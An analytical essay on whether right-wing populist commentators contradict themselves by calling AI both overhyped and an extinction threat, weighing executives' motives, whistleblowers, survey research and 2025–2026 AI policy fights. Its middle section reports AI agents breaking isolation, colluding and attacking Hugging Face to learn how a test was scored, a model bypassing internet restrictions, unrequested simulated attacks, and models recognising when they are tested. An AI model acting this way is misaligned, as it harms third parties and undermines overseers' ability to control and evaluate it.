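The sales motive makes a warning much weaker evidence, reducing what would have been a 50% belief in the danger to 14%. But even a warning from a company that always warns wouldn't lower our initial belief. Warnings would be evidence against the danger only if companies were more likely to warn when there was nothing to fear. That could happen if a company kept quiet about real dangers, as tobacco companies did, and advertised imaginary ones. Even then, the effect might be small. If the companies warned with probability 0.5 when the danger was real and 0.6 when it wasn't, a 10% belief would fall only to about 8.5%.

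A reader who starts with a much lower estimate, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance of danger, should raise it only to about 1.5 in a thousand after hearing the companies' warnings, and could reasonably go on ignoring them.

Populist commentators are in an awkward position because they quote the executives' boldest forecasts as proof of the danger and also tell their audience that these men can't be trusted. Daniel Horowitz accused Altman of lying about public money. Bannon says the executives are acting for money and power, which would be good reasons to exaggerate. He hasn't said they made up the danger, so he isn't contradicting himself. But he treats their forecasts as though they had no such motive, and his own account of their characters implies that his listeners should give the forecasts only a little weight.

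Bannon could reply that he quotes the executives as evidence against them. If an executive says he is trying to build a machine that will make all our decisions, that is some evidence of what he wants, even if he tends to boast. This reply is fair, and it supports Bannon's view that the executives are irresponsible, but it doesn't show that they can succeed. To show that, Bannon needs evidence from people with less to gain.

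### What Jacob Coxon gave up

Coxon, who trained AI models for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that the people who build AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade is over, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

Coxon left Anthropic after four months. Employees have to stay for six before they own any of their shares, so by his account he gave up all of his (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). AFP's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) reports that most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires when the company went public that November. It is unclear how much his shares would have been worth, but the loss was probably large.

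However, he kept his shares in OpenAI. He told Mills he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That was true, but if frightening talk raises the value of AI companies in general, his warning could still have made him richer. AFP's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that at Stanford on 9 November he called the shares "blood money" and said he liked money. After people mocked him for this, he pledged to give the full value to AI safety organisations, which removes most of his financial motive if he keeps his promise. He had also become famous, which some people value more than money, though he told AFP the attention surprised him.

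Coxon's sacrifice is stronger evidence that he was sincere than that the danger is real. People have given up everything they owned because a preacher told them the world would end on a particular date. Coxon's belief deserves more weight than theirs because he had worked on the systems himself, but he could still have misunderstood the systems or absorbed his colleagues' fears.

We also heard about Coxon because he resigned. Suppose that 1,000 researchers work at the leading labs, and that each has a 0.4% chance of resigning with a public warning if the danger is real and a 0.1% chance if it isn't. For a researcher picked in advance, such a resignation is four times as likely if the danger is real. But the chance that at least one of the 1,000 resigns this way is about 98% if the danger is real and 63% if it isn't, a ratio of only about 1.6. Learning that somebody has quit would therefore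 raise a 10% belief that the danger is real to about 15%, while the resignation of a researcher picked in advance would raise it to about 31%. Several such resignations would be much stronger evidence than one. Mills notes that other researchers have left over safety, particularly from Google, but they had worked there for years and presumably kept their shares.

According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon wrote in his post that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in public to seem reasonable and are more frightened in private. If so, the companies are playing down the danger, whereas we would expect them to exaggerate it if they had invented it as marketing.

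Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon the next day. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals match what people want. Hubinger still worked for Anthropic, so he had more to gain from its success than Coxon did. But if he were trying to advertise the company, he would be unlikely to tell customers that his own department had no plan.

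### Evidence from outside the companies

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is harder to dismiss as advertising, because the victim reported it first. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, then reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how a test was scored.

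Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with no AI to sell, tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The figure for an earlier OpenAI model was 6.3%. Academics have found other reasons for concern. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

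Outside evaluators aren't wholly independent, because they can't test an unreleased model unless the company gives them access. Good test results are also less reassuring than they used to be, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave worse elsewhere. Coxon told Mills that models now recognise when someone is testing them, and Anthropic warns in its filing that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned.

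These findings support part of the danger claim, that AI agents can exceed the limits people set for them and do real damage. They don't show that a superintelligence is coming or that it would kill us. Someone who ignored everything the companies said could still conclude from the findings that the worry deserves attention.

Treating each of these warnings as independent evidence would overstate their combined weight. A company's warning with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and a resignation with a ratio of 4 would together raise a 10% belief to 40% if they were independent. But Coxon and Amodei worked in the same building and had seen many of the same results, so if one of them is wrong, the other may be wrong for the same reason.

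### The pauses of 2026

Amodei gave up little by calling for a slowdown, but the companies also stopped some of their own work. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, it paused most other work on its most capable models after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some riskier training for several weeks. It also promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who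 warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

A company that had invented the danger to attract investors would have little reason to delay its own products, so the pauses are some evidence that the companies' warnings are sincere. But even a cynical company might stop work after its agents had hacked somebody, to avoid lawsuits and stricter laws. The pauses were also responses to present dangers such as hacking, so they are weaker evidence that the executives fear extinction.

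At other times, the companies have acted less in keeping with their warnings. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, Nolan reports, yet his company is still trying to build more powerful systems, so it is natural to conclude that he can't believe his own estimate.

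Coxon, who has no reason to flatter his former employer, offers another explanation. He thinks people at Anthropic understand the risks but expect everyone else to behave irresponsibly, so they believe they have to build the technology first. This view could be sincere and also convenient for someone who is becoming very rich.

A company would best show its sincerity by giving up a valuable product before it had hurt anyone, while its rivals carried on. OpenAI came closest in late September, when it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Two months later, OpenAI's revenue was nearly 20% below its internal forecast. The missing model may have contributed to the shortfall, although customers might just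 have preferred Anthropic's models.

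## Why do the same outlets carry both claims?

Commentators have sponsors, audiences and grudges, so they, like AI executives, may have reasons for what they say besides believing it. Some of the outlets they appear on have run the two claims about AI very close together, and *War Room* has run both within a single hour. There are at least five possible explanations, and several could be true at once.

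### Three consistent people, one inconsistent outlet

The most important explanation is probably that an outlet has many contributors, and they disagree. Less obviously, a majority of contributors can accept each of several claims that cannot all be true, even if no contributor holds contradictory views. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed this problem in 2002.

Suppose that an outlet has three contributors, who vote on three propositions.

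| | AI will become superhuman | AI threatens humanity | AI can threaten us only if it becomes superhuman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | No | No | Yes |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Alice thinks that AI will become superhuman and take over, and that only a superhuman AI could threaten humanity. Ben agrees that only a superhuman AI could threaten us, but he thinks nobody will ever build one. Carla also thinks nobody will build one, but she thinks a stupid machine could start a nuclear war. Each of them is consistent, but their majority views can't all be true: that AI threatens humanity, that it can do so only if it becomes superhuman, and that it won't become superhuman.

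Joe Allen of *War Room* is something like Alice, and Jim Rickards, who worries about computers in the nuclear chain of command, is something like Carla. Daniel Horowitz may be closest to Ben, though he hasn't said that only a superhuman machine could threaten us.

List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a group's rule works for any mix of consistent opinions, counts every member equally, and settles each proposition in the same way, based only on what the members think of that proposition. Any such rule will sometimes produce a set of views that is inconsistent or incomplete.

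An outlet could avoid the contradiction by letting the editor decide, but then the contributors would no longer count equally. It could also have them vote on only two of the questions and deduce the third answer, but then the same three contributors could produce opposite editorials, depending on which two questions they vote on. If they vote on whether AI will become superhuman and whether only a superhuman AI could threaten us, they must conclude that AI is no threat. If they vote on whether AI threatens us and whether only a superhuman AI could do so, they must conclude that AI will become superhuman.

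*War Room* and Blaze Media don't vote to set a position on AI, and they don't need one. The example matters more for their audiences, because a listener who trusts a programme and accepts whatever most of its speakers say may end up with a set of beliefs that none of those speakers holds.

This explanation fits the record well, because most of the contradictory statements come from different speakers. These speakers also hold more than two positions. James Poulos, Blaze Media's editor at large, wrote in 2026 for The Blaze that AI had become "the perfect scapegoat" for older American failures. He thinks the country may now have to rely on AI more than it otherwise would. His view is far from both Horowitz's talk of a "scam" and Steve Bannon's talk of a demon.

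But disagreement alone doesn't explain the choice of speakers. Bannon could have promoted a financial writer who loves AI shares.

### A shared suspicion

Rickards and Allen disagree about whether superintelligence is possible, but neither trusts the people who say they are building it. Many populists think the heads of AI companies, along with their friends on Wall Street and in Washington, are out for themselves. People like that might sell the public shares in something worthless, or build something deadly if it would make them rich. The suspicion therefore supports both claims, even in versions that contradict each other.

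In this example with invented numbers, a listener expects one of three outcomes: AI is a fraud that never amounts to much, AI ends human control, or AI turns out about as well as the companies promise. If he assumes the executives are honest, he gives these outcomes chances of 5%, 5% and 90%. If he assumes they are self-dealing, the chances are 40%, 30% and 30%.

At first he thinks there is a 20% chance that the executives are self-dealing, so he puts the chance of a fraud at 12% and the chance of losing control at 10%. After a year of *War Room*, he is 90% sure that they are self-dealing, and the chances rise to 36.5% for a fraud and 27.5% for losing control. Both have roughly tripled without contradiction because they still add up to less than 100%, but he can't consistently become confident of both.

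I think this explains a good deal about why the same outlets carry both claims, but it does much less to show that either claim is true. Even if Sam Altman is greedy, his greed would be very weak evidence about whether his models will keep improving, and the 40% and 30% in the example have to come from some other source.

People can also distrust the powerful without attacking AI, as Poulos does. He blames years of corruption, fraud and self-dealing by the people in charge for wrecking the middle class, and says the COVID lockdowns finished off many people's ability to cope. He argues that many Americans had already lost hope by the time capable AI arrived, and that they turned on the "clankers" because machines are easier to fight than downward mobility. If he is right, some of the anger at AI has little to do with AI. That would be a reason to check the angry people's arguments more carefully,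 though those arguments could still be correct.

### Gold and newsletters

*War Room*'s sponsors include businesses that sell gold and financial newsletters. Gold dealers do well when listeners fear for their savings and move them out of shares. A newsletter that promises to predict a crash is easier to sell to people who expect one. These sponsors benefit when Bannon gives a "storm warning" about the economy or recommends Rickards, who tells readers to hold fewer shares.

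However, a motive does not prove that sponsors influenced the commentary. Sponsors also choose programmes, and a gold dealer would want to reach an audience that already distrusts Wall Street, so the gloomy commentary may have attracted the money. The populist right's hostility to bankers is also much older than the AI boom, so Bannon may well have said the same things without sponsors.

Money also explains only one of the two claims. Telling customers that a machine is about to kill them wouldn't sell much gold, since gold wouldn't protect them, so the sponsors would presumably prefer that Bannon talk about the crash and leave superintelligence alone. Fear of any kind may keep people listening, and a bigger audience is worth more to every advertiser, but that would apply equally to crime, war and disease, so it doesn't explain why Bannon picked AI.

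As with Dario Amodei's warnings about AI, a motive to exaggerate would make Bannon's warnings of a crash weaker evidence without making them false.

### Dead and alive

Perhaps some people just don't mind contradictions. Psychologists have argued about this for more than a decade, mostly with the help of Princess Diana.

In *Dead and Alive*, Wood, Douglas and Sutton (2012) asked 137 students about conspiracy theories of Princess Diana's death. The more strongly students believed that she had faked her death, the more strongly they believed that she was murdered. In a second study, of 102 people, those who found it more likely that Osama bin Laden was already dead when American special forces raided his compound also found it more likely that he was still alive. Wood and colleagues traced the link to a belief in a cover-up. Someone who is sure that the authorities are lying will be more open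 to any story that contradicts the official account.

The finding is weaker than it looks, although it seems to fit the populist right's view of AI well, with the companies' promises as the official story. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen criticised it in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Beliefs Systems* (2018). He noted that two of the three researchers behind it had since come to doubt a related idea, that conspiracy theorists have closed systems of belief in which each theory props up the others, but had not acknowledged the problem with their own study.

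A small example illustrates the statistical problem. Ten people rate two incompatible theories from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Eight of them accept the official story and give both theories a 1. One doubter gives the theories a 4 and a 2, and another gives them a 2 and a 4. Nobody agrees with both theories, but the correlation between the ratings is about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is strongly positive, because eight people reject both.

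*Just Dead, Not Alive* (van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues, 2023) checked whether this was happening. It reports four new studies, though people sometimes describe it as a reanalysis. The 7,641 participants, all adults in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, rated 28 pairs of contradictory theories and said whether they believed the official account of each event.

| Group | Correlation between belief in contradictory theories |
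|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.40 |
| People who believed the official story | 0.43 |
| People who rejected it | −0.13 |
| People who rejected it, dead-or-alive pairs only | −0.25 |

So doubters who thought that a person was dead were less likely to think that they were alive. Van Prooijen said that some people do believe both, but that they are "the exceptions, not the rule", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Conspiracy Theorists May Not Always Think Rationally*. The results were less clear where the contradiction was weaker. Among Dutch participants who rejected the official account of climate change, those who thought that it was real but not man-made were somewhat more likely to think that it didn't exist.

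*Still very much dead and alive* (Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky, 2026) has since reopened the argument by combining data on 8,590 people from eight earlier studies, including van Prooijen's four. It converted each rating into a probability and counted a person as incoherent if their probabilities for two incompatible theories added up to more than 100%. By this test, 58% of the people most given to conspiracy theories were incoherent about at least one pair, compared with 11% of the others.

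That is a big difference, but the test is strict. On a five-point scale, it counts agreeing with a theory as a probability of 75% and choosing the midpoint as 50%. The test therefore classes someone who agrees that Diana was murdered and chooses the midpoint on whether she faked her death as incoherent, because the two probabilities add up to 125%. I doubt that everyone who chooses the midpoint means "as likely as not". Far fewer people agree outright with both theories, on average below 3% in van Prooijen's studies.

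Miani and colleagues anticipated this objection and ran an experiment in which 469 Americans stated their probabilities directly, from 0 to 100. They judged invented events, such as the disappearance of a politician's eight-year-old daughter from a ski school. Conspiracy-minded participants were again more likely to give incoherent answers, even about innocent explanations such as a fall from a cliff and an avalanche, so part of the effect seems to be a general carelessness about logic. The researchers think the rest comes from a worldview that makes people receptive to any story in which the authorities are scheming.

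The two groups' findings can both be right because they partly answer different questions. Van Prooijen's group found that doubters who believe one theory aren't generally more likely to believe its rival. Miani's group found that conspiracy-minded people more often give the two theories too much combined credence.

#### From students to commentators

These findings apply to Bannon or Horowitz only to a limited extent. The participants were members of the public who rated statements in a survey and had nothing to gain from their answers. Commentators talk for a living and may not believe what they broadcast.

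Most of the claims about AI are compatible, unlike those about Diana, so there is also less to explain. A commentator can coherently be 80% sure that AI shares are in a bubble and 30% sure that AI will end human control, because both could be true. Probabilities that add up to more than 100% are incoherent only when the claims exclude each other, and no speaker in this record has clearly made two such claims.

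The research is a better guide to how an audience might accept both claims. Lukić, Žeželj and Stanković (2019), in *How (Ir)rational Is it to Believe in Contradictory Conspiracy Theories?*, surveyed 252 people in Serbia and then interviewed some of those who had endorsed conflicting theories. One way interviewees reconciled the theories was to focus on what they saw as the core of both and play down the details that clashed. A *War Room* listener could easily do the same by treating the tech leaders' bad intentions as the core of both claims and whether their technology works as a detail.

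### Enemies both strong and weak

Umberto Eco, an Italian novelist and scholar who grew up under Mussolini, listed 14 features of fascist thinking in his 1995 essay *Ur-Fascism*. One is portraying enemies as "at the same time too strong and too weak". Followers must feel humiliated by their enemies' wealth and power but also believe they can beat them, so speakers keep shifting their emphasis between the enemies' strength and weakness.

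Describing Bannon's rhetoric as the kind in which enemies are both strong and weak does little to explain why he uses it. The description seems to fit, since he calls tech executives horsemen of the apocalypse one month and incompetent "boy geniuses" another, but it only restates the pattern we are trying to explain.

Eco suggests that portraying an enemy as strong makes people angry, while portraying it as weak gives them hope. But nearly every underdog needs both anger and hope. A union organiser tells workers that the company is powerful enough to ruin their lives and also that it will give in after a two-week strike. She isn't a fascist, and she may well be right on both points. So the pattern alone isn't evidence that Bannon is a fascist.

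The remark also fits Bannon less well than it seems to, because he describes a group of men as weak and the machine they might build as the strongest party. People who are too foolish to run a country can still build something dangerous.

### The same argument on the left

American progressives also mix the two claims, so gold dealers and fascist habits of speech are probably not the main cause.

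Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, complains in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* that even politicians who distrust Silicon Valley repeat its forecasts. His main example is Bernie Sanders. In the autumn of 2025, Sanders said in a report that AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs in ten years. The key source for this number was ChatGPT, which his staff had asked to go through federal job descriptions and estimate which occupations were most at risk. The following February, Sanders told the Senate that "some very knowledgeable people" thought superintelligence could threaten the human race, and he later met one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky.

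Scherer is right about the 97 million figure, because a chatbot's estimate of how many people chatbots will replace is unreliable. He is less persuasive when he tries to discredit Yudkowsky by pointing out that Peter Thiel once funded Yudkowsky's think tank, since the funding has no bearing on whether Yudkowsky's argument is sound.

Scherer himself believes that language models produce plausible text whether or not it is true, that this can't be fixed, and that giving the models tools to make them "agents" often multiplies the errors. He cites a 2025 study in which AI made programmers 19% slower although they thought it had sped them up. The study is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI helps them, but it is weak evidence about what later models can do.

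His financial argument is better, and it doesn't rely on any of this. Many data centres depend on loans that fall due within a few years, so a crash could come even if AI does transform the economy, but a little later than investors expect.

The American left also holds both claims, and as at Blaze Media, they come mainly from different people. Scherer tells the left that it can't consistently hold both, as Jon Stokes tells the right. Sanders and Bannon share a long-standing hostility to billionaires. This gives some support to the idea that suspicion of the powerful attracts both claims, although one senator and one critic are a small sample.

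Poulos thinks left-wing and right-wing critics of AI have much the same underlying complaint, that AI uniquely threatens our humanity. In his account, left-wing critics talk about justice and Marx's idea of human nature, while right-wing critics talk about spiritual sickness and stolen souls.

### What the wider right-wing press says

Examples like these can't show whether right-leaning outlets in general dwell on the dangers of AI. Two studies of news coverage come closer.

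*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 7,893 American articles about harms from AI, published by 69 news sites between January 2022 and October 2024. The study used a language model to sort the harms into categories and took each site's political leaning from Media Bias/Fact Check, a rating service. In coverage of the safety and failures of AI systems, outlets on the right concentrated on extinction and loss of human control, while outlets on the left wrote more about systems that weren't capable or robust enough.

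That is roughly the division between threat and hype, with the right on the side of threat. But only 5.8% of the articles, about 460, came from outlets on the right, and the researchers illustrated the contrast with examples without counting how often it appeared. These outlets also wrote more about misuse and bias than about extinction. About 43% of their articles covered deliberate misuse of AI, and 36% covered discrimination or toxic content, often complaints that chatbots were "woke" or biased against conservatives.

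*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by the same researchers, did count existential risk, in 16,312 articles from 27 countries. It appeared in 9.1% of the articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. I wouldn't put much weight on this gap of 2.3 percentage points, because the model that sorted the articles scored only 0.60 overall on a scale where 1 is perfect. The figures also combine many countries, so they may not describe the American right.

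The two studies provide little evidence about these outlets. Both relied on news articles, so they leave out podcasts such as *War Room*, and the global study also excluded sites that the rating service called questionable or conspiratorial. Both stopped a year before the November 2025 arguments over a bubble and a backstop. Neither measured how often an outlet called AI overhyped, so they can't show how often one outlet makes both claims.

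### How to tell the explanations apart

The five explanations do make different predictions, and someone with enough patience could test them.

| Explanation | What we should find if it matters | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Many speakers | Few people contradict themselves, even where the outlet does | Every claim about AI, sorted by speaker |
| Shared suspicion | Critics are kinder to AI when they trust whoever controls it | Comments on AI that allies or ordinary people run |
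| Sponsors | Warnings of a crash increase after a gold dealer starts to advertise | Transcripts and advertising records |
| Tolerance of contradiction | Listeners give incompatible claims probabilities that add up to over 100% | A survey of the audience |
| Rhetoric | A speaker's enemies are strong when he wants alarm and weak when he promises victory | Transcripts, sorted by what the speaker is asking for |

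A little evidence already points to shared suspicion. Horowitz attacks giant data centres but likes narrow AI that runs on people's own devices, where no technology mogul controls it. This isn't decisive, because he also objects to the land and electricity that data centres use, and small devices need less of both.

Testing whether sponsors influence coverage would require a comparison group. Suppose a programme warned of a crash 10 times a month before it signed up a gold dealer as a sponsor and 16 times a month afterwards. If similar programmes without such a sponsor went from 8 warnings a month to 13 over the same period, then five of the six extra warnings probably reflect the news, and the gold dealer accounts for one at most. Emails in which a sponsor asked for gloomier coverage would be much better evidence, though outsiders rarely see them.

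Sorting the claims by speaker would be the most useful first step, but also the most laborious. *War Room* alone broadcasts more than 1,000 hours a year. A language model could do the first pass, but a person would have to check who was talking, because swapped names, like those in the October 2025 transcript, could make two people who disagree look like one person contradicting himself.

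## What have these commentators pressed for, and did they hold to it?

Outsiders can check what Steve Bannon asked politicians to do about AI, and whether he was still asking for it a few months later, more easily than they can find out his motives. The same test works for Joe Allen, Daniel Horowitz and Glenn Beck. It is most informative when a demand is risky to make. A commentator risks almost nothing by opposing a bailout that nobody has proposed, but may lose listeners by criticising Donald Trump in front of Trump's own supporters.

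### The moratorium of 2025

In the spring of 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the budget bill that contained Trump's tax cuts. Bannon opposed it because he saw it as a favour to large technology companies. Democrats and many Republican governors opposed it too. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

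The vote count understates support for the moratorium. Ted Cruz, who had fought for it, voted to remove it once he was going to lose anyway. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if everyone else opposed the moratorium, four Republicans were enough to defeat it. *War Room* may have helped persuade one or two of them. But governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups were pressing the same senators, so it is hard to tell how much influence Bannon had.

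A person could oppose the moratorium whether he thought AI was hype or a threat. Someone who thinks chatbots are a scam wants his state to be able to punish the scammers, and someone who fears superintelligence wants as many restraints on AI as possible. The populist right could therefore easily unite against the moratorium, but their opposition is weak evidence of what any of them believed about AI.

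State law is also a weak defence against superintelligence. If Utah banned dangerous experiments, a company could run them in Texas, and people in Utah would be no safer. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah who opposes broad pre-emption, seems to accept this. He argues that Washington should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave deepfakes, fraud and children's safety to the states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

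### Pre-emption returns

Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that by November 2025 Republicans in Congress were again looking for a way to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order instead. The order directed government lawyers to fight state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast.

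Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) argued that a president cannot block state AI laws by signing an order, though many headlines said Trump had done so. A president can send lawyers to court and withhold money, but the laws stay in force unless Congress or a judge overrides them.

The order made opposition more expensive for the populist right, because Trump had now put his own name to pre-emption. Bannon criticised it anyway.

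The White House also pressured individual states. Fiefia had written a bill that would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a Utah House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate. In June, Fiefia ran against a sitting Republican senator in a primary and won 69.5% of the vote. Voters may have had other reasons to choose him, but the White House's disapproval didn't stop him from winning, and he plans to bring the bill back.

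A bipartisan House proposal in June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states, signed a letter against it. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, covered only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would have barred states from placing new duties on them in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, proposed what she called "floor preemption" instead.

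Under a floor, federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws remain in force. Suppose Congress gave companies 30 days to report a safety incident and Utah gave them 15. A company would have to meet Utah's deadline in Utah under a floor, but would have 30 days everywhere under full pre-emption.

Speaking to the panel that Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said inconsistent state rules are especially costly for small businesses. His group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The complaint is reasonable, and a federal floor wouldn't fully resolve it, since companies would still have to track stricter states' rules. Congress hadn't settled the matter by the start of December 2026.

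This dispute put Bannon on the same side as Anthropic, one of the companies he distrusts. HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter, describes two rival networks of political committees. Leading the Future wants a single national framework for AI and raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Its donors include Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First opposes pre-emption, and Anthropic has reportedly given $20 million to a nonprofit associated with it. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries.

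Anthropic was paying for the outcome Bannon wanted on pre-emption, which complicates his charge that the largest labs want rules as a "moat". This doesn't imply that he took Anthropic's money or advice.

### Bailouts

Horowitz has been the most consistent. He argued against a government rescue of the AI companies in November 2025, and a year later, with AI shares falling, he made the same argument with better figures. He relied on the valuation claim both times, so he didn't need to decide whether AI was dangerous. Bannon raised the same worry less specifically when he told NPR that new rules might let the companies shift financial risk onto the public.

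On 29 October 2026, progressives in the House of Representatives introduced a resolution declaring that there should be no bailout if the AI bubble pops. HR NEWS points out that this was a warning, since nobody had formally proposed a bailout. Such a resolution mostly records an opinion and would not by itself stop the Treasury from lending. It would lapse when that Congress ended in January unless the House adopted it first. It is unclear whether Horowitz or Bannon supported it. Their silence would mean little, because a right-wing commentator has few reasons to praise a progressive resolution five days before an election.

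A crash would be the real test of this demand. On 29 September 2008, 133 House Republicans voted against the bank rescue, and it failed. The Dow Jones index fell 777 points that day. Four days later the House passed a revised version with 26 more Republican votes. Some of the members who switched had presumably been sincere in their opposition. Horowitz may find it easier to hold out because he doesn't face voters, but he has not yet had to choose between opposing a bailout and protecting his listeners' retirement savings.

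### Bannon and Sanders on one stage

On 15 September 2026, Bannon and Bernie Sanders spoke one after the other to nearly 300 people at the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). The institute had published 33 principles in March, including that humans must remain in charge of AI and that companies should be accountable for its effects.

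The two men wanted very different policies, especially toward China. Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar announced a bill to permanently ban the development of superintelligence. Sanders also hoped that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to restrict the exchange of chips, technology and knowledge with China and to remove Chinese nationals from American labs.

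"We're not doomers," Bannon told the audience, though he said he still wouldn't give the tech leaders "carte blanche". This was milder than his earlier language. In October 2025 he and Beck had signed the Future of Life Institute's statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public wanted it and scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. Sanders, who shared the stage with Bannon, was now proposing a bill with a stricter version of that prohibition. NPR doesn't report that Bannon endorsed the bill, and it saw little sign that the two men agreed on how to regulate AI.

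The event may have done more to encourage politicians on the left. According to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026), Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, though she may already have intended to.

### What Bannon told NPR

Bannon gave his fullest list of demands in the interview NPR published on 16 September. Trump had just said that the only guardrail AI needed was a "smart president", meaning himself. Bannon responded, "This is one we're going to have to disagree on."

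He called for immediate executive action while Congress worked on longer-term legislation, but he did not specify what that action should require, so it is hard to say what would have satisfied him. He wanted the government to take its time over a permanent regulatory system and suggested something like the Atomic Energy Commission.

NPR reports that Bannon had "demanded a slowdown" in AI development but did not want to halt it in the United States. These positions are compatible, since development can slow without stopping. His line "I want to shut it down" comes from the interview's remarks on China, and out of context it could be mistaken for a call to shut down AI altogether.

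But this was a weaker demand than he had made in June 2025, when he said of the AI revolution, "It must be stopped". He could reconcile the two by calling for a ban on superintelligence and allowing all other AI. He would then have to say how to tell them apart, because the companies he would allow to continue say they are trying to build superintelligence.

The Atomic Energy Commission is also an odd model for Bannon, who says we are summoning a demon, because it produced nuclear weapons and promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it. Congress created the commission in 1946 and abolished it in 1974, largely because critics thought an agency couldn't police an industry it was also promoting. Perhaps Bannon only meant that the regulator should be powerful and permanent.

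#### The plan for China

Bannon's plan for China at least addresses the main objection to slowing AI development. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that Congress couldn't impose a moratorium because the United States would "lose the race to China", and Trump gave a similar reason. Bannon replied that Washington could first cut China off from American technology, "because we give them everything", and then regulate without rushing.

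If American labs were six months ahead and stopped work, China would catch up in six months at its current speed, or in 12 months if losing American technology halved that speed. Designing a regulatory agency and getting it through Congress might easily take three years, and the cut-off would have to slow China to a sixth of its current speed to delay it that long. That seems optimistic, because Chinese companies train their own models and make some of their own chips. Bannon's plan would therefore probably provide some extra time, but less than he implied.

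Expelling Chinese researchers might even speed up China's AI development. NPR cites a Carnegie Endowment study of 100 top Chinese AI researchers who worked at American companies or universities in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions years later. Bannon wants to hold China back, but his policy would send people like these to work for it. In 1955, the United States deported the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen on suspicion of communism, and he went on to lead China's missile programme.

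The danger claim also doesn't justify the expulsions, because a superintelligence that escaped from an American lab would be just as dangerous if every employee had been born in the United States. Bannon needs a separate argument about spying. That argument may be good, but it concerns which country should have the technology.

#### What he got

Two weeks after the interview, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on safety audits. It is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). So Bannon got neither the regulator nor anything binding on the companies.

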